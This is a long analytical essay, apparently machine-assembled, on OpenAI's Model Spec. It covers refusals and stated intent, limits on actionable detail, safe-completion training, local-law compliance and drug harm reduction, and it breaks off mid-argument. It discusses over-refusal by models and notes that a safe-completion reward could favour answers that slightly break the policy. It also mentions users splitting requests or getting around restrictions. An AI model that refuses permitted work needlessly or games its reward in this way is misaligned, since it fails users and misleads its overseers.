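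Some requests can't be fulfilled in a way that is both useful and safe. In its May 2024 announcement, OpenAI mentioned a security company that wants phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or other private details, to train software to detect them. Only realistic emails would be useful as training data, and a scammer could send those unchanged. Whether the request is safe to fulfill therefore depends on whether the company is what it claims to be. OpenAI could check that more reliably by verifying a business customer's identity than by having a model judge a claim in a prompt.

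### Honest people who phrase things badly

Some people who ask how to get away with shoplifting, 20 in every 100 in the invented figures, don't plan to steal. They might be criminology students, or a shopkeeper who thinks the quickest way to find the gaps in her security is to think like a thief. Refusals most hurt people who write bluntly or in a second language, while a practiced liar gets an answer. Because the assistant may not ask what they meant, people who are refused have to realize for themselves that explaining their purpose would help.

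A good refusal can fix much of this. If the assistant says that it can't help anyone steal but can explain how shops prevent theft, the shopkeeper can accept the offer and a novelist can say what her plot requires, without either having to defend her motives. The ideal reply in the May 2024 Model Spec was only "I can't help with that", which gave them nothing to respond to.

An explanation that comes only after a refusal is weaker evidence, since the user now has a reason to invent one. OpenAI's examples don't cover this case. The assistant should probably accept the explanation and give the same limited answer that the shopkeeper gets, because that answer is meant to be safe enough even if the explanation is false. But if a user announces a theft and then says that he was joking and owns the shop, the assistant has much less reason to believe him, and helping him would look a lot like the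 bomb compromise that OpenAI rejects.

It is also uncomfortable to refuse a person because of what others who use the same words tend to want. Someone who announces a crime can't complain of this, since the assistant is responding to what that person said, but the honest student has more reason to object. The best reply to her is that the assistant is declining a task, without accusing her of anything, and will help with almost any other version of her project.

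### Human misuse

OpenAI has always admitted that thieves can learn from the answer given to the shopkeeper. In May 2024 it wrote that knowledge can sometimes be used this way. It called such use "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and pointed to its Usage Policies, under which it may act against the user's account. By October 2025 OpenAI had replaced the remark about knowledge with a concession that the situation is "not ideal", but that withholding all knowledge that could "in theory" have a negative use would be impractical.

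The later wording is better because it admits a drawback, although "in theory" is too mild. Some shoplifters will certainly look up how shoplifting works. But the same answer makes their knowledge less useful. If 95 shopkeepers learn which shelves to watch, stealing from those shops becomes harder for all thieves, including those who have never used a chatbot.

OpenAI is right that a thief who pretends to own a shop is to blame for what he steals, and that the assistant responded reasonably to what it knew. But few people would be persuaded by a gun dealer who sold to every customer and described each shooting as human misuse. Blaming the user works as a defense in the shoplifting case because there are separate reasons to think that answering the shopkeeper does more good than harm. OpenAI doesn't use this defense to justify giving out drug recipes or instructions for making biological weapons.

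The threat of action against accounts is also unlikely to stop many shoplifters. The thief's question looks the same as the shopkeeper's, and the theft happens in a shop, so OpenAI will probably never hear about it. Even if it did, losing a ChatGPT account is a small penalty for someone already willing to risk a criminal conviction.

Enforcement works better against misuse that leaves a pattern in OpenAI's records, such as an account that produces thousands of nearly identical scam emails, than against a single question about shoplifting, which is not unusual. In its rule on transforming text that users supply, OpenAI says that a model often lacks the context to recognize misuse by itself, and that OpenAI may block specific requests or monitor for unusual activity.

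For petty theft, then, most of the protection has to come from leaving detail out of the answer. That is acceptable when a mistake would likely mean a shop loses some stock. If OpenAI removed the limit on detail because it expected enforcement to deal with abuse, the human-misuse reply would be much harder to defend.

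## How much detail an answer may contain

A user with an innocent purpose can still ask for something the assistant must withhold. In its section on information hazards, the Model Spec (October 2025 version) tells the assistant not to provide "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. OpenAI makes this a root rule, with no exception for users who have good reasons. The assistant gave the shopkeeper a list of common shoplifting methods once she explained why she was asking, but it should not give her instructions for using them, whatever her reason.

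### The methamphetamine example

OpenAI illustrates the clause with methamphetamine. The assistant must not give a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations. It may describe the drug in general terms, name its chemical components without saying how to combine them, and explain its dangers and legal status. OpenAI says the ban on recipes also covers informational and historical questions. So the assistant can tell a historian that the German army gave its soldiers methamphetamine in the Second World War, but not how to make the drug.

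OpenAI doesn't explain why the user's purpose makes no difference here, but the reason may be the greater potential harm. A thief who poses as a shopkeeper may steal some stock, but a drug maker who poses as a historian and gets a working recipe can supply a whole town. Refusing also hinders honest people less, because a historian rarely needs exact temperatures and a forensic chemist who does has better sources.

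The February 2025 Model Spec dropped the first draft's allowance for information that was easy to find online, so the assistant should withhold a recipe even if a library book contains it.

The clause's scope is unclear. Read literally, "could harm people" covers chainsaws and kitchen knives. OpenAI clearly doesn't mean to ban advice on those, since in another example it wants the assistant to correct a user's loose grip on a knife and treats merely recommending professional guidance as a violation. Lock picking is a less clear case because it is a legal hobby in many places, but a burglar would use the same steps. The assistant should probably explain how locks work but not give a guide to opening a particular front door.

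A user might also split a request for a recipe into many questions, each general enough to answer. The assistant would then have to recognize what its answers provide together, which is harder than judging a single message.

### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI makes one exception to the clause by letting the assistant translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify, encode, format or correct the grammar of text that a user has put directly into the conversation, even if the result would normally count as an information hazard.

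OpenAI's example is a request for a German translation of a question about buying cannabis. This request barely needs the exception, because the question contains no dangerous detail. The exception matters more when someone pastes in a drug recipe in Spanish and asks for it in English, which the assistant should generally provide under OpenAI's wording.

OpenAI's main reason for the exception is weaker when the user can't read Spanish, because they arguably don't already have the recipe in a form they can use. But translation software would give them the same result, and refusing would hinder people doing legitimate work, such as moderators who need to label dangerous posts.

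The assistant may only use what the user has supplied. If a pasted recipe leaves out a temperature or gets one wrong, the assistant must not supply or correct it, although it may fix the spelling. It may summarize a page whose text the user pastes in, but it may not fetch dangerous content from just a link or a title, because the assistant would then be supplying the content.

Other rules still apply. If the user says he wants the translation so he can start cooking, he has shown illicit intent, and the assistant should refuse under the separate clause on illicit behavior. OpenAI also limits the exception to information, so an assistant with a payment card should not order illegal goods even if the user calls the order a "translation" of his shopping list.

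### From flat refusal to partial help

In an example that appears in both the February and October 2025 versions, a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb. In February, OpenAI's ideal answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In October, the assistant still declines to give instructions for making weapons or explosives, but it explains that they could cause real-world harm. It then offers to describe the general process engineers follow when working on remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. OpenAI also changed the example's title from "Refusing to help build a bomb" to "Safely responding to a request to help build a bomb".

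The new answer isn't obviously better. Someone who wants a bomb doesn't want to hear about robotics, and a novelist would probably rather hear how bomb disposal teams work. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the example in which the assistant, after refusing to help with a bomb, may not give the volume of a sphere. The difference is presumably that the user in that example said he was building the bomb, whereas this one only asked for the steps.

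Partial help works better in some of OpenAI's other examples. When a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the assistant refuses in the February version but writes the advertisement without the exclusion in the October version. In October's response to the request for an ISIS recruitment pamphlet, the assistant declines, then outlines how such pamphlets tend to work and how to recognize that someone is being drawn in, which would be useful to a worried parent or teacher.

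OpenAI kept the flat refusal for a user who asks how to turn a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen into a larger amount, and added a note that a "hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent". The user remarks that the sample is too small to infect a person reliably, but doesn't announce an attack.

OpenAI's approach changes both how the model refuses and how much it may answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method for making refusals more constructive, aims to change only how the model refuses. The model should still refuse what it refused before, but add explanations and safer alternatives.

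### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI adopted safe completion in the Model Spec in September 2025, a month after releasing GPT-5, which it had trained with the method. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training and the problem it was meant to solve. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. That worked for openly malicious requests, but small changes in wording could switch a model from one response to the other.

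The team, all from OpenAI, gave the company's o3 model two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short post about the same work, gives a simpler example: a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display could be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. Such requests are "dual-use", meaning the answer has both harmless and harmful uses.

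GPT-5 declined to give the details even when the question read like an exercise. It pointed the user to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to write a checklist of questions for the supplier.

In the first of two training stages, the team gave a reasoning model a request with the relevant safety policy and recorded its reasoning and answer. They then trained the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so that it would learn to apply the policy without seeing it. The model learned to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

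In one training example, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The assistant declines to help, warns that this is illegal and suggests saving up for the earbuds. It also mentions "the obvious ethical issues", which comes close to the moralizing that the Model Spec tells it to avoid.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Yuan and colleagues score each answer for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both between 0 and 1, and multiply the two:

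reward = h × s

An answer can count as helpful because it does what the user asked or because it serves the user's underlying goals in some other way, for instance by suggesting a good alternative. Suppose a student asks how people make methamphetamine. With invented scores, four possible replies might compare like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
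| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview of the drug and its dangers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The team multiplied the scores, so the full recipe earns zero, however helpful it is. Averaging would have given it 0.5. A bare refusal earns little, so the model can score higher by saying something useful.

The last row shows a possible weakness. Yuan and colleagues want the model to be as helpful as it can while strictly obeying the policy, but under their formula a small violation can raise the overall score if it makes the answer much more helpful. To prevent this, the safety score has to fall sharply as soon as an answer violates the policy.

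The team also rewrote the policy on illicit behavior, which determines when the model should refuse. Under the old policy, the model refused any request that asked for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", which means that an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Troubleshooting can count as well as instructions. If a user asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods. But if the user clearly says they want to cause harm, the model should politely refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

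### What the training changed

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, varying only the safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. Those two models differ in many other ways, including general ability, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the effect of the training.

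The team used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them in a category covering unlawful activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labeled the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

In the controlled experiment, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point. Much of that gain probably comes from better refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 on the helpfulness scale and a refusal with some safety education scores 2. In the other comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

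The exception was malicious prompts about illicit behavior, on which the controlled model with the new training was slightly less safe than the one OpenAI had trained to refuse. This isn't very surprising, since a model that tries to give a malicious user some useful information will occasionally give too much. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, because the new training also made unsafe answers less harmful on average. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

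The team then asked reviewers to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, using their own judgment and without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model in 30%. Similarly, they rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3 in 32%. Flat refusals seem to have made the models much less helpful without making them safer overall.

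OpenAI used safe-completion training across its GPT-5 models, but ChatGPT users can no longer choose either model from the second comparison. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's retirement for that August. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, later models should give the same kind of answer, but they may not do so as reliably as GPT-5 Thinking did.

### Intent and detail together

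A request has to pass both tests to get a full answer. The table applies them to some simple cases:

| | General information | Detailed, actionable steps |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of illicit intent | Answer. Crime: a car owner asks what methods thieves commonly use. Drugs: a student asks what methamphetamine is and why it is dangerous. | Give an overview without the steps. Crime: a novelist asks exactly how to steal a particular model of car. Drugs: a chemistry teacher asks for a methamphetamine recipe. |
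| Clear illicit intent | Refuse. Crime: a man who says he will steal his neighbor's car asks what methods thieves commonly use. Drugs: a man who says he wants to make methamphetamine asks what chemicals it contains. | Refuse. Crime: the would-be thief asks exactly how to steal his neighbor's model. Drugs: the would-be drug maker asks for the recipe. |

The novelist and the chemistry teacher lose something they might have used well, but they still get part of an answer.

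Someone who is about to take ecstasy and asks how to avoid overheating doesn't clearly fit anywhere in the table. They have probably admitted that they are going to break the law, but they are asking how to avoid getting hurt. Any figures in the answer may also look like the kind of detail the assistant should leave out.

### When safety depends on numbers

Numbers often separate an overview from a recipe. OpenAI's clause mentions quantities, temperatures, durations and calculations. In its fireworks answer, GPT-5 offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

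But safety advice often needs numbers too. Cannabis edibles can take two hours to start working, and people who don't know this sometimes eat a second portion because they think the first one failed. Telling them to wait at least two hours helps more than telling them to be patient. Adults taking acetaminophen, a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in large amounts, also need to know the maximum daily dose. Otherwise they have to guess how much is safe.

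OpenAI is concerned about instructions and calculations that "could amplify the risk of harm", which seems to allow numbers that reduce it. But the same number can do both, because a maximum safe dose shows a careful person where to stop and also gives someone thinking about suicide a rough idea of where the danger begins.

The fireworks question raises the same problem. The user asked for the chance of a misfire, which anyone running a legitimate display needs to know. GPT-5 withheld it along with everything else and recommended the manufacturer's data sheet. A licensed professional can reasonably rely on that instead, but someone who gets a pill from a stranger at a party has no data sheet to consult.

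## Laws that differ from country to country

Portugal treats possession of a small amount of a drug for personal use as an administrative matter, while Singapore can send the person to prison. Early versions of the Model Spec gave the assistant no instructions about such differences. In the May 2024 and February 2025 versions, OpenAI only commented that legality can be complicated and may depend on where the developer and the user are.

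By 27 October 2025, OpenAI had instructed the assistant to operate within "applicable legal constraints", including local law for "local deployments" of a model. OpenAI doesn't define a local deployment, but the term seems to mean a version of a model offered in a particular country and adapted to the law there. Following local law has to be consistent with the red-line principles, and models "will still provide safety-critical information, add further context, or refuse requests" where those principles require it. If local law changes an answer, the assistant has to tell the user.

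OpenAI probably introduced this wording on 12 September 2025. According to its release notes, it first ranked root rules above system rules that day, and the law clause is now a system-level rule. The same day, it added a note about guiding principles to its page on OpenAI for Countries, a program for governments. OpenAI listed no change to the clause in its release notes for October 2025, December 2025 or August 2026.

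The new wording, "legal constraints", is broader than the February 2025 wording, which only required the assistant to refrain from illegal activity. Mowshowitz welcomed that earlier limit. Legal constraints could also include duties to say certain things. OpenAI evidently expects some such duties, because it tells the assistant to identify any information it adds for legal reasons.

### Whose law applies

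OpenAI mentions the developer's and the user's locations as examples of what might determine which law applies. OpenAI's own location and the place where the user will act might also determine it.

Suppose a company in Berlin runs a travel app on an OpenAI model. A woman in Toronto uses the app to plan a week in Singapore and asks whether she can bring her cannabis gummies. Adults may possess cannabis in Toronto, in Berlin and, under state law, in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. But Canada forbids taking it out of the country, and she could go to prison for having it in Singapore. If the assistant based its answer only on whether possession is legal in Toronto, it could get her arrested.

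Different laws can apply to an answer and to what the user does. Whether OpenAI or the developer may provide an answer depends mainly on the laws where they do business and where the user reads it. The laws where the user acts mainly determine whether she commits a crime. OpenAI's clause on applicable laws covers the assistant's own conduct, so it mostly concerns the laws on providing the answer. The laws on the user's act matter more for the clause on illicit behavior, which covers what the assistant helps other people do.

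None of the countries in the gummies example forbids telling a tourist that cannabis is illegal in Singapore. The assistant should just tell her.

Sometimes an activity is legal but the content a user requests about it is not. German law allows nonprofit clubs to grow cannabis for their members but bans advertising for cannabis and for the clubs. If a club in Berlin asks for a catchy poster to attract members, the assistant would be producing an illegal advertisement. It could probably still write a plain factual page explaining how to join.

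Some laws also apply to people while they are abroad. Singapore punishes its citizens and permanent residents for taking drugs in other countries, so a Singaporean student who smokes cannabis from a licensed shop in Toronto breaks Singaporean law but not Canadian law. It would be unreasonable for the assistant to ask everyone in Toronto about their citizenship before discussing cannabis, but if the student mentions being from Singapore, a good answer would mention that they could be punished there.

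The law of OpenAI's home country is the least attractive choice of which law to apply. US federal law forbids possessing cannabis, so applying it to everyone would mean refusing to tell Canadians about shops that their own provinces license. OpenAI has to obey American law in running its business, but telling a Canadian where to find a legal shop in Canada doesn't break that law.

### One question in four places

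Imagine that an adult asks, "Can I have cannabis here, and where can I get it?" The rules for recreational use are roughly as follows:

| Place | Possession | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Up to 30 grams of dried cannabis in public. The minimum age is 18, 19 or 21, depending on the province. | Shops and websites that the provinces license or run |
| Germany | Up to 25 grams in public and 50 grams at home, from age 18 | Up to three plants at home, or a growers' club, open only to people who have lived in Germany for at least six months |
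| Colorado | Up to two ounces (about 57 grams) from age 21 under state law. Federal law forbids any amount. | Shops that the state licenses |
| Singapore | Illegal. The penalty for a small amount is up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, or both. | None |

The assistant can answer the first half of the question wherever the law lets it discuss drugs. Telling people what is illegal often helps them obey the law and doesn't help them break it.

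The second half is easy in Canada, where the assistant can suggest a licensed cannabis shop much as it would suggest a wine shop. Germany is more confusing, because a tourist there may carry 25 grams but has no legal way to buy it. Ordinary shops can't sell cannabis, and the clubs don't admit visitors. An assistant that knows only that Germany legalized cannabis might mistakenly send a tourist to look for a shop.

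The user in OpenAI's German translation example wants to ask almost the same question. The assistant doesn't need to know the law to translate the question. The user might be in Vienna, where recreational cannabis is illegal, and whoever they ask can tell them so.

In Colorado, state and federal law conflict on cannabis. If "illicit" meant illegal under any law that applies, the assistant would have to refuse to name a state-licensed cannabis shop in Denver, which seems clearly wrong. A good answer would name some shops and mention where federal law still matters, for instance in Rocky Mountain National Park, which is federal land, or for foreigners, who can lose the right to enter or stay in the country. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up moving cannabis to a less restrictive federal category, but reclassification wouldn't by itself legalize recreational possession.

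In Singapore, the assistant should say there is no legal source and explain the penalties. Courts there presume that anyone with more than 15 grams is trafficking, and trafficking more than 500 grams can lead to a death sentence. Refusing to discuss drugs would leave a traveler without information that might keep them out of prison.

The assistant often won't know where the user is. OpenAI forbids it to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse, but that doesn't rule out asking which country the user is in, which the assistant needs to know to answer correctly. It could also give a conditional answer that covers the likely places.

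Guessing a user's location from technical data is risky. A phone abroad often sends its data through the owner's home network, so a Canadian in Singapore can appear to be in Toronto. If the assistant then tells them that cannabis is legal, they might spend years in prison. The opposite mistake is less serious, since it might only keep someone in Toronto from using cannabis legally. The assistant should therefore state which place it has assumed, particularly when it says something is legal.

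### How a fixed rule can depend on local law

OpenAI can vary the system-level clause on applicable laws between products and countries, but the clause on illicit behavior is a fixed root rule. Whether buying cannabis is illicit also seems to depend on the place, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the rule can stay fixed when the conduct it covers varies.

If "illicit" means illegal wherever the user acts, the rule is fixed but what it forbids varies by country, just as "obey the speed limit" is one rule although the limit changes from road to road. The assistant would help someone buy cannabis in Toronto and refuse in Singapore. This reading would also put every national law at the top of OpenAI's ranking, including the Taliban's ban on schooling for older girls. The assistant would have to refuse the algebra lesson plan, and OpenAI couldn't make an exception through a system message.

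OpenAI might instead have a single worldwide standard of wrongdoing in mind. That works well for theft and forgery, which are crimes nearly everywhere, but badly for cannabis. If the standard counts buying cannabis as illicit, the assistant should refuse to direct a Canadian to a licensed shop. If it doesn't, the root rule gives the assistant no reason to refuse to help someone in Singapore find a dealer. The law clause might still give it a reason, but only if the answer itself would be illegal.

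The text better fits a compromise in which the root rules could set the same minimum restrictions everywhere, and local law could add restrictions but never remove them. OpenAI describes legally required omissions as going "above and beyond the boundaries in this Model Spec", and a system-level rule can't override a root rule. Under this reading, the assistant still couldn't give anyone a methamphetamine recipe in a country that had legalized making the drug. OpenAI could, however, have a local version leave out the subject of growing cannabis if a country banned all discussion of it.

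This would also explain why OpenAI put the law clause at the system level. A root rule has to work for every copy of a model, but a system message can specify which country a local version serves and what the law there requires.

The compromise doesn't settle whether the minimum includes finding a dealer in Singapore. The assistant should refuse either way, but the reason affects what it has to tell the user. OpenAI requires a legal notice only for omissions that the Model Spec's own limits don't already require. If buying from a dealer is illicit under the root rule, the assistant can decline without mentioning any legal requirement, but if it withholds the information only because Singaporean law restricts the answer, it has to say so.

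The difference in rank mainly affects what OpenAI itself can change, and has little practical effect for users and developers. OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Model Spec groups root and system instructions together as "hard rules" that neither users nor developers can override.

### Telling users what the law removed

When the assistant leaves something out of an answer because of local law, it must say in that answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. Suppose a country bans instructions for growing cannabis, and a user asks for a history of hemp farming. The assistant could write the history and note that it has omitted growing instructions because national law bans them. The user then knows what is missing and can look for it elsewhere.

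The assistant must also identify anything it adds because of the law, such as a government-required health warning. OpenAI also tells it to preserve "user agency" and to avoid undermining people's ability to form informed opinions. An accurate health warning is compatible with that instruction. Obeying a law that made chatbots deny that cannabis has any medical use would conflict with it, even if the assistant labeled the denial as a legal requirement, because some users would believe the denial.

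Some governments also forbid companies from revealing what they were ordered to remove. OpenAI would then have to break either the law or its own disclosure rule, and the clause doesn't specify which. The assistant could avoid misleading the user by declining the whole question, but an unexplained refusal would still fall short of the notice OpenAI promises.

Disclosure also depends on knowing that the law caused an omission. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content, examined how far AI models' answers reflect national laws against criticizing leaders and governments. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes a test of widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The board found some of the models significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression.

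That pattern may arise without anyone deciding to obey those laws, because people in repressive countries publish less criticism of their rulers for models to learn from. A disclosure rule won't reveal a bias picked up in training, since the model has no particular omission to report. The board warns that users may be experiencing restrictions on speech "by proxy", with limited transparency. Answers about drugs could be biased in the same way if a model learned mostly from official anti-drug material in one language and from franker health advice in another.

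### Safety information where the law restricts it

OpenAI promises that people will have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. Russia's rules on drug "propaganda" severely test that promise. A 1998 federal law forbids spreading information about how to make or use illegal drugs or where to get them. Since March 2026, Russia has also required warnings on many books and films that mention drugs.

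Russian courts have applied the ban to safety advice for people who use drugs. In 2018 a Moscow court fined the Andrey Rylkov Foundation, a charity that works with drug users, 800,000 rubles for an article in its newspaper about reducing the risks of synthetic stimulants. Similar advice from a chatbot to a Russian user might well break the same law.

Suppose someone in Moscow tells ChatGPT that a friend has taken an unknown powder and is now confused and very hot. Telling the user to call an ambulance and cool the friend down is plainly safety-critical, and probably legal even in Russia. Now suppose nobody has taken the powder yet, and the user asks how to avoid overheating. The answer might prevent the emergency, but it looks much more like the article that led to the fine.

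OpenAI's wording suggests that the assistant should answer at least the first question, whatever the law. The assistant follows local law only as far as the red-line principles allow. OpenAI also writes that its models will "still" provide safety-critical information where those principles require it, which implies that local law does not always come first.

The Model Spec seems to let a local law override some of OpenAI's ordinary rules, but not its promise of safety information, which is a red-line principle. Under another red-line principle, localization "(except as it relates to legal compliance)" should never override any Model Spec rule above the guideline level. This exception could be read as permission to drop safety information whenever a law demands it, but it concerns the more detailed rules in the rest of the document, not the red-line principles.

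OpenAI doesn't define "safety-critical", so its promise may or may not cover advice on avoiding overheating. The promise also applies only to OpenAI's own consumer products, so a Russian company's app, or a version built for a ministry, could omit the information without breaking it.

OpenAI has not had to keep this promise in Russia, because it has left the country off its list of places where people may use ChatGPT. Some people there may still be able to reach the service. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) analyzed connection tests from 74 countries over two weeks in April 2026. In Russia, 3.8% to 8.1% of tests showed signs of interference, depending on which of five Western AI addresses was tested. Most connections therefore looked normal, but being able to load a website doesn't mean the company will let the visitor open an account.

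Milder conflicts are more likely in countries that OpenAI serves. In France, presenting drug use favorably can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros. But French law has recognized harm reduction as part of public health policy since 2004, so advice on avoiding an overdose is very different from praise for the drug.

Singapore is a harder case because in 2019 its parliament made it an offense to instruct someone in taking a controlled drug while knowing, or having reason to believe, that they intend to take it. Even safety advice to a user who has announced such a plan could arguably fall under that law. If OpenAI wants people there to benefit from its promise, it will have to decide how much legal risk to accept.

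### Localized versions of ChatGPT

In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a program that offered governments help with data centers and a ChatGPT for their citizens adapted to the local language and culture. The company aimed for ten projects in the first phase. It presented the program as a way to spread "democratic AI" and as an alternative to authoritarian versions.

OpenAI explained its approach in more detail in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), which describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. The company wrote that localization may affect a model's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

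That is a stronger promise than the one in the Model Spec, because the February post says localization will not override OpenAI's binding rules and leaves out the exception for legal compliance. But the post then says ChatGPT will tell users about content omitted "due to legal requirements", so OpenAI clearly still expects the law to change some answers. Such omissions can alter the balance of facts in an answer even if every remaining sentence is accurate.

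The post also lists disclosure in each response among the commitments for OpenAI's own consumer products. The October 2025 law clause applies this duty to local deployments without limiting it to consumer products. The difference matters for the Estonian pilot, which is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for schools and universities. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require administrators of such subscriptions to follow the consumer commitments.

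Plans for the United Arab Emirates raise harder questions than a school curriculum does. On the day OpenAI published its post, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in Semafor that the company was building a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government with G42, an AI company whose chairman is a brother of the country's president. This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

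OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, changing answers only where Emirati law prohibits content and telling users when it does so. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law. The user would at least learn that a restriction exists. But if the assistant cannot discuss the question at all, it is hard to see how it can also preserve the user's ability to form an informed opinion.

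OpenAI's consumer promises don't seem to cover the government version, because officials would get it through their employer. Officials could still use the global ChatGPT, and OpenAI points out that its consumer products always offer people a transparent alternative. That helps officials who know that the two versions differ and feel free to use the global one.

OpenAI adapts a model for a country by training an existing one further, since building a new model for each country would cost too much. Albergotti notes that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can sometimes get around their restrictions. A local version might therefore sometimes discuss a banned subject or refuse to discuss a permitted one. Such a refusal would be serious if the user were asking about an overdose.

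OpenAI has continued to make agreements with governments. In November 2026 it agreed deals with Abu Dhabi on government services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). Later that month it announced a partnership with Chile to support AI use in public administration, train civil servants and help startups. Neither kind of work requires a model with different rules about crime or drugs.

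Governments can also influence a company without a local version of its model. For Brazil's 2026 elections, OpenAI committed to complying with an ordinance from the national electoral court and gave the authorities a dedicated portal for legal and content-related requests.

### Should a model follow local law?

OpenAI justifies following local law mainly by appealing to "universal access to AI". If it ignores a country's law, the government may block ChatGPT, and people there would lose help with homework and medical questions as well as the forbidden answers. In the April 2026 tests, Voidly found ChatGPT blocked outright in one country and signs of interference in 12 more. But governments block foreign services for many reasons, so those figures don't show that obeying local law would have kept ChatGPT available.

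A government that threatens a ban could also use the access argument to demand one concession after another, because almost any restriction is better than losing the whole service. OpenAI needs limits that it will keep even if a country bans its service, and providing them is presumably one purpose of the red-line principles.

A better argument, at least for democracies, is that citizens have a right to make their own laws. Germany's parliament decided after long public debate that adults may carry 25 grams of cannabis and that shops may not sell it. People can reasonably disagree with that policy, but a company in San Francisco has no better claim than the parliament to set it. Following local law also means the model doesn't have to judge which drugs should be legal and impose that one view on hundreds of millions of people.

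This argument is much weaker where the people bound by a law had no say in it. Neither the Emirati monarchy's political line nor the Taliban's ban on schooling has democratic authority. Even an elected government can pass a law that persecutes a minority. OpenAI's red lines rule out helping with persecution, but they don't clearly cover lesser injustices, such as silence about gay rights.

The democratic argument supports obeying restrictions on selling drugs more strongly than restrictions on information about them, because voters need that information to decide whether to change the law. A user who learns that Singapore bans cannabis can still argue against the ban, but that is harder if ChatGPT leaves out the evidence about cannabis.

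Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because people can run small open models on their own phones without restrictions. If he is right, censoring ChatGPT will achieve less than governments hope. Refusing to censor it will also protect fewer people than supporters of that policy expect, because anyone who can install an open model can get an uncensored answer without OpenAI. But someone who has an ordinary phone and whose friend has just collapsed probably still depends on ChatGPT, so a promise to provide safety information is most valuable if it holds in countries where the law discourages providing it.

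## Whether drug-safety information counts as helping

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT she plans to take ecstasy at a party tonight and asks how to avoid overheating. In most countries her plan involves a crime. Harm-reduction services, which health departments and charities have run since the 1980s, often get questions like hers.

One of these services is the needle exchange, which gives sterile needles to people who inject drugs and collects used ones, because shared needles spread HIV and hepatitis C. Another provides naloxone, a medicine, often a nasal spray, that blocks the effects of opioids such as heroin and fentanyl and can restore the breathing of someone who has overdosed. A third, drug checking, lets people find out what a pill or powder contains before they take it, either from a laboratory or with a test strip.

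Naloxone, drug checking and needle exchanges differ in how closely they are involved in taking the drug. Naloxone is useful only after someone has taken too much. Drug checking happens beforehand, and a bad result sometimes persuades people to throw the drug away. A needle exchange gives people equipment to inject with. A chatbot can't supply any of these, but it can tell people what to do about an overdose, where to get a pill tested, or how to avoid an infection.

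### What OpenAI has said

In the May 2024, February 2025 and October 2025 versions of the Model Spec, the clauses on law, illicit behavior and information hazards don't mention people who are going to take a drug and want to do it more safely. OpenAI doesn't appear to have discussed adults in this situation in its commentary or release notes either.

*Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, an article in the online drug-policy magazine Filter, describes asking ChatGPT whether it should advise people about drugs. ChatGPT replied that it would not give dosing advice or guidance on how to use them. This reply is weak evidence about OpenAI's policy, since models' descriptions of their own rules are often inaccurate.

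### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing the woman at the party has four steps:

1. Taking ecstasy is illicit.
2. She has said that she will take it.
3. Advice on taking it more safely is guidance for taking it.
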